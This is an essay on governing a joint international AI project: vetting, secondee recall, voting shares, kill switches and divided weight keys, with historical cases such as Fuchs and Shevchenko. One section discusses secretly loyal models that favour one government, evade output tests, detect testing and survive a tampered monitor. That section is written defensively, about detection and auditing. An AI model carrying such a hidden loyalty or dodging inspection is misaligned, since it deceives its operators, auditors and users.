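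Britain's MI5 had a report that the physicist Klaus Fuchs was a communist. It gave the report little weight, partly because it came from a Nazi consulate, and the bomb programme badly needed physicists. When Fuchs went to New York with a British team in December 1943, the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared him. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on the plutonium bomb. He confessed to spying in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

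In a joint project, every partner depends on the others' vetting, and a foreign service can try to place its agent through the partner with the weakest checks. A second American interview might not have caught Fuchs, since the useful records were in Britain and Germany. It would have helped more if British officials had shared their doubts and let the Americans judge how reliable the source was. A modern project could require partners to pass on any serious concern about a candidate, even if they have decided to accept the risk themselves.

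American- and British-born staff spied too. Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York, approached Soviet intelligence in 1944, when he was 19 and working at Los Alamos. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him because the main evidence came from Soviet messages that the United States had secretly decoded. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, also from New York, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage and was sentenced to 15 years. George Koval, from Iowa, worked at Oak Ridge for Soviet military intelligence and left for the Soviet Union in 1948 without facing charges. Alan Nunn May, a British-born physicist, spied at the project's laboratory in Montreal.

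A rule that admitted only native-born Americans would have kept out Fuchs and Nunn May, but also Peierls and most of the other British scientists, and it would have let in Hall, Greenglass and Koval.

Stricter compartments would have reduced what Fuchs could learn about other people's work. But his own job included calculations on implosion, the method that made the plutonium bomb possible, and Hall worked on implosion experiments. Under Groves's rule, both men would still have had access to some of the most valuable secrets. Nobody can say how much longer the bomb would have taken without Oppenheimer's open discussions.

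### The French scientists at Montreal

Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, two nuclear physicists from a Paris laboratory, escaped to Britain in June 1940 with France's supply of heavy water, which is useful for running a reactor. Halban later became the first director of the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Other scientists there, including Pierre Auger, Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt, had ties to General Charles de Gaulle's Free French movement.

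Britain had made promises to the French scientists about patents and France's future rights. American officials later complained that Britain had not told them about these promises before Roosevelt approved the Quebec Agreement. The agreement barred disclosure to third parties, so France had no right to learn about the bomb.

When de Gaulle visited Ottawa in July 1944, Auger, Guéron and Goldschmidt decided that he should know about the project, and Guéron told him in a brief private conversation. Later that year Halban travelled to newly liberated Paris with British permission but against Groves's wishes, and met his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had joined the Communist Party. Halban maintained that he had given away no nuclear secrets. Pressure from Groves kept him from working or leaving North America for about a year.

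Guéron and his colleagues broke the project's secrecy, but unlike Fuchs, they told de Gaulle, the leader of an allied movement, whom they regarded as the head of their own country, that the project existed. They also had an obligation to France before they joined, and neither Britain nor the United States had settled what would happen to it. If officials had agreed to brief de Gaulle themselves, the three scientists would have had much less reason to do it. A joint project should ask recruits and partner governments about earlier promises before anyone starts work, and write down what each home government will learn and from whom.

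### How the partnership ended

Britain's position weakened after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it, according to a US State Department paper on atomic energy. But the agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the exchange. The last member of the British mission left Los Alamos in April 1947.

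Britain then built its own bomb under William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, and tested it in 1952. The United States had kept the plants and most of the documents, but the British scientists remembered what they had learned. In a joint AI project, the country with the data centres could shut out its partners just as quickly.

### NATO and operational control

NATO has few forces of its own. When a member state assigns a battalion to it, the state keeps full command, which is authority over every aspect of the unit. The state may give a NATO commander operational control, the power to direct the battalion in a specific task, usually within limits of time or place. The commander can then order the battalion to guard a bridge, but can't discipline its soldiers or stop their government from withdrawing them. Governments also attach conditions known as caveats, such as a ban on operations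 outside one region.

In June 1999 Russian troops reached Pristina airport in Kosovo before NATO troops did. Wesley Clark, the American general who was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered the British general Mike Jackson to block the runway. Jackson refused because he feared a fight with the Russians. Both men consulted their national superiors. Jackson's superiors in London supported him, and he did not block the runway.

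A joint AI project on this model would direct secondees' daily work, while their home governments kept control of their pay, discipline and recall. This would at least make clear who has the final say. The partners could list their caveats before work began, for example that one country's staff will not help develop cyber weapons, and managers could plan around them. But a government could still withdraw its people when the project most needed them, and an engineer who refuses an urgent order may be acting within the terms her government agreed.

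### International staff and the Shevchenko case

The UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and bars member states from trying to influence them. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, has a similar rule in its founding convention, so a French engineer on its staff may not take instructions from the French government.

Both the Soviet and American governments used Arkady Shevchenko while he worked for the UN, despite the rule against outside instructions. Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat, became a UN under-secretary-general in 1973. By his own account, Moscow still expected him to serve Soviet interests. In 1975 he contacted the Americans and asked to defect, but the CIA persuaded him to stay in his post and spy for it. When Moscow called him home in the spring of 1978, he refused and defected openly.

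The UN Charter may still help an honest official, who can cite it when her ambassador asks for a favour. It helps her less if her next job, her pension and her family all depend on the government she refuses. Many Soviet staff at the UN were on secondment and had to return to Soviet service afterwards.

Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official working for the UN, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983 and resigned from Soviet service. The UN did not renew his contract, and a UN tribunal upheld that decision in 1984. The International Court of Justice let the ruling stand in 1987. An AI project that wants independent staff should therefore employ them directly, on contracts that don't depend on their home government's consent.

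Most people who do research at CERN are not on its staff. It employs fewer than 3,000 people, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists remain employed by universities and institutes elsewhere. When CERN ended its cooperation agreements with Russia in November 2024, several hundred people affiliated with Russian institutes lost access, but Russian citizens who worked for institutes in other countries could stay. Excluding people based on their employer was fairer than excluding them based on their citizenship, though it still punished many scientists for their government's war.

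CERN's convention also excludes work for military purposes and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available, so its physicists have few secrets worth stealing. A project that trained frontier models would have to guard the model weights, so it could adopt CERN's staff rules but could not be as open.

### One country leads

In a lead-nation project, one state makes most decisions, and its partners accept limits on what they can see or block. The Manhattan Project mostly worked this way, although Britain kept some rights of consent. On 4 July 1945, British representatives on the Combined Policy Committee formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

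Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, gave the partners more influence. Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, describes how it worked in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

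Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 per cent of the votes, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, the threshold fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

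American control was temporary. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40 per cent and began to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. The United States had accepted this renegotiation so that the project could start quickly. Nine years of American advantage did little harm with satellites, but if an AI project produced an extremely powerful model in its first five years, a later renegotiation might come too late to matter.

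A lead nation can act quickly in a crisis, and its staff know whose order is final. But foreign staff may feel that they are helping another country dominate their own, which gives their governments an effective argument when asking them for information.

### Proposals for a joint AI project

Researchers have used "CERN for AI" to mean several different things. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a large safety project, modelled on CERN and the international fusion experiment ITER, that would get access to models through agreements with leading developers. The companies would keep their weights and could presumably let the agreements lapse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers an international project that develops frontier models itself. It suggests that such a project would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy and might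 be easier to secure than many separate developers.

It is uncertain whether bringing the work together at one site would make it more secure. One site is easier to guard than ten, but a project with ten governments would draw recruits from all of them, and a ministry in each may want reports.

The most detailed plan for an institution modelled on CERN is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The founders would be EU countries, other European countries including Britain and Switzerland, and Canada. The board would consist of political representatives, because a supposedly neutral board might invite covert influence. It would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions on scaling up and releasing models, but would not intervene in daily operations.

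In 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed José Bustani, the head of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that his dismissal was unlawful, but by then he had a successor. The director of a CERN for AI would need a fixed term and clear grounds for dismissal. Otherwise, a powerful member state could control the staff by threatening to remove the director.

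Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would found the project with eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and hold 52 per cent of the votes. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the models under contract.

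Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and its eight allies 15 per cent together, so the founders' combined 67 per cent would barely meet the voting threshold. If the eight had equal shares and one refused, the United States would need votes from countries that joined later. But if nobody else had joined yet and only the founders' shares counted, the United States would hold 78 per cent of the votes by itself, and the allies' only protection would be the rule that six founders must agree.

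A third plan leaves out both the United States and China. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills and resources but not enough of either to reach the frontier alone. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership could "call home" many of them. But the figure includes people born in, say, France who now work in California, and some of them would return knowing an American lab's methods.

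Abecassis and colleagues expect researchers to join "in the service of their homelands and of humanity". A recruit who tries to serve both may face a conflict when her homeland wants to use a model in a way the other partners think reckless.

The plans answer some practical questions better than others:

| Question | Petropoulos and colleagues | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
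| Who hires? | The executive director picks the leadership team | The contracted company, presumably | The project's leaders, presumably |
| Who vets? | Left open, but vetting could become stricter as models improve | Left open | Left open |
| Who dismisses? | The board can replace the director, who can dismiss other leaders | The company dismisses staff, presumably; members choose the company | Left open |
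| Who can halt training? | The leadership day to day; the board approves major scaling | Leaders of all founding members have access to kill switches in the data centres | Left open |
| Who controls the weights? | The institution, with access to the most sensitive models for full members only | Founding members each hold a part, and six of nine must agree to unlock them | Founding members decide |

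Vetting is the weakest part of all three. Petropoulos and colleagues sensibly oppose nationality requirements in hiring, which they think would drive away talent. They cite EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, as a warning about restrictive hiring rules. Its recruitment drive added only 21 people, bringing its staff to 36, though it blamed a lack of administrative staff and the rarity of the experts it needed. But someone has to check a candidate who has lived in four countries, and each country may refuse to show its records to the others. Each government could send any concern in a short written note to a joint vetting office, which would make its own decision, so that no single partner could place or block a recruit without giving a reason.

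If the contracted company in Forethought's plan is American, its staff remain subject to American export orders, whatever share of the votes the allies hold. The founding treaty would need to protect access for partners' staff, and Congress would have to put that protection into American law. Roosevelt promised Britain that atomic collaboration would continue after the Second World War, but the promise was never made law, and Congress ended most of the collaboration with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

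Forethought also suggests that allies could press the United States to join by threatening to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. The threat might work, but it would make every Dutch or Korean engineer in California look like someone whose government could order her to leave.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a model that would avoid some of these problems, in which companies build AGI and people and institutions around the world own shares in them. Staff would answer to one employer, and foreign shareholders could vote but would have no right to direct individual engineers. The company's home government would still have more power over it than any foreign shareholder.

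### Kill switches and divided keys

A kill switch in each data centre would let a partner stop a run it considers dangerous, or prevent the host country from taking over the machines. But if any one of nine governments could use it alone, each could threaten to halt the project to win concessions, and if all nine had to agree, the switch would be almost useless. A reasonable compromise would let any founding member pause training for 72 hours and require a vote to extend the pause.

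The project could encrypt the stored weights and split the key into nine parts, so that any six would unlock the file but fewer would reveal nothing. This would protect only the stored copy, because the chips need usable weights while a model is training or answering questions, and whoever controls the building might get at them then. The divided key would make it harder for the host to restart a model after a shutdown, but would not by itself stop the host from seizing one already running. Preventing that would take special hardware or a kill switch that works before the host's soldiers reach it.

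### Models with a hidden loyalty

The partners may also fear that one country's staff could make a jointly built model secretly favour their government. The model might give that country's negotiators slightly better advice, overlook software flaws that the country's intelligence service wants to exploit, or leave an inconvenient fact out of a report to another partner. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing.

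According to the paper, researchers can already train such loyalties into openly available models as a demonstration, and tests that examine only a model's answers can miss them. The paper also mentions a public frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This shows that a model can give one person's opinions special weight, but not that anyone deliberately trained it to do so. No public case shows a government's staff planting such a loyalty in a shared model.

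Ordinary bias can look similar. A model that has learned mostly from English-language text may favour American assumptions even though nobody intended it to. Inspectors could ask the model for advice on a trade dispute between Canada and Japan, then swap the countries' names and compare the answers. A consistent difference would be worth correcting whatever its cause, but it would not prove that someone had introduced it deliberately.

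If the loyalty appears only in rare circumstances, such tests will probably miss it. If one question in ten million would reveal it, inspectors who ask 100,000 random questions have about a 1 per cent chance of asking one that does. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that a model may detect when someone is testing it, and that asking models directly about objectives researchers have hidden in them has had mixed success.

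Inspectors can also look inside the model for signs that it gives one country special treatment. This is difficult because every capable model contains a great deal of information about the United States or China, and a narrow loyalty may leave little trace. Monitoring a model in use could limit it to helping the country in small, subtle ways, but a saboteur with access to the training process might also tamper with the monitor.

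Records of how the project built the model may therefore be more useful than questioning the finished model. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that auditors examine training data and training code as well as the model. If a joint project kept the batch records that a single lab needs anyway, and drew the approvers required by the two-person rule from different countries, inspectors could trace a suspicious change to the people who made and approved it. If inspectors found no suspicious changes, the partners would have more reason to trust the model, but no proof that nobody had tampered with it.

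Inspection also creates a security risk. If nine governments each sent four inspectors with full access, 36 more people could examine the weights, and some might report what they learned to their own labs. To limit this risk, inspectors from different governments could work in mixed teams on the project's machines and take away only their written findings. Each government could still submit private test questions, so that no other partner would know what to hide.

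### A recall in the middle of a training run

Suppose six countries run a joint project with 400 staff, 40 of them secondees from one partner, Country B. On day 50 of a 90-day training run, the host country announces that its armed forces will use the finished model. Country B objects and orders its secondees home within a week.

The project first has to confirm the order with B's government through an agreed contact, because a forged message could empty a control room. It then removes the 40 secondees' power to copy weights or change the run, as it would for anyone about to leave. They keep access to the documents they need to brief their successors. Nobody should search them more closely than other departing staff just because their government is angry.

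The departures affect some teams much more than others. The secondees are a tenth of the staff, but suppose they include five of the twelve engineers who can repair the training software. If nobody takes a day off, twelve engineers can cover three eight-hour shifts with four on each, while the remaining seven can put only two or three on each. If computing costs $5 million a day, a ten-day pause to train replacements costs $50 million. A fault that the smaller team overlooks for two days wastes $10 million, so the pause saves money only if it prevents more than five such faults.

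On cost alone, the project should probably keep going. But if B's staff also ran some of the safety tests, the other partners should not release the model until an independent team has repeated those tests. And if the run shows signs of dangerous behaviour that only the departing experts understand, a pause is worth far more than $50 million. The project could have avoided part of this dilemma by capping each partner's share of any essential team at a quarter. B would then have supplied only three of the twelve engineers, and nine would remain.

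B might also use its kill switch. Under the 72-hour rule, it could stop the run for three days, at a cost of $15 million, while the board argued about the military contract. If the project saves its progress every hour, the stop would erase at most an hour of training. The run would restart after 72 hours unless the other partners voted to extend the pause.

The secondees' obligations depend on the command model. Under NATO's rules, B may withdraw them, and a secondee who obeys breaks no promise to the project. If they had joined as independent international staff on direct contracts, B could not end their jobs by recalling them, though it could still threaten their later careers. In a lead-nation project, the host might cut off B's staff before the week is over and continue without them.

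Some of the 40 may want to resign from B's service and stay. The project may hire them directly, after checking whether they can lawfully remain in the host country. It should warn them that B may treat them as defectors and put pressure on their relatives, and it should not press anyone to decide that week. It should also let anyone who wants to leave do so. Groves kept Halban in North America for a year to protect what Halban knew, and a lab that did the same would have trouble recruiting from abroad afterwards.

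Secondees who return home will remember the project's methods, and B's officials will want to hear about them. A confidentiality clause may restrain an honest engineer, but she may struggle to honor it when the government that ordered her home asks what she knows. The founding agreement could instead give a departing partner a written account of the research it had already paid for, without the weights or later results. Secondees could then refer officials who ask for more to that document.
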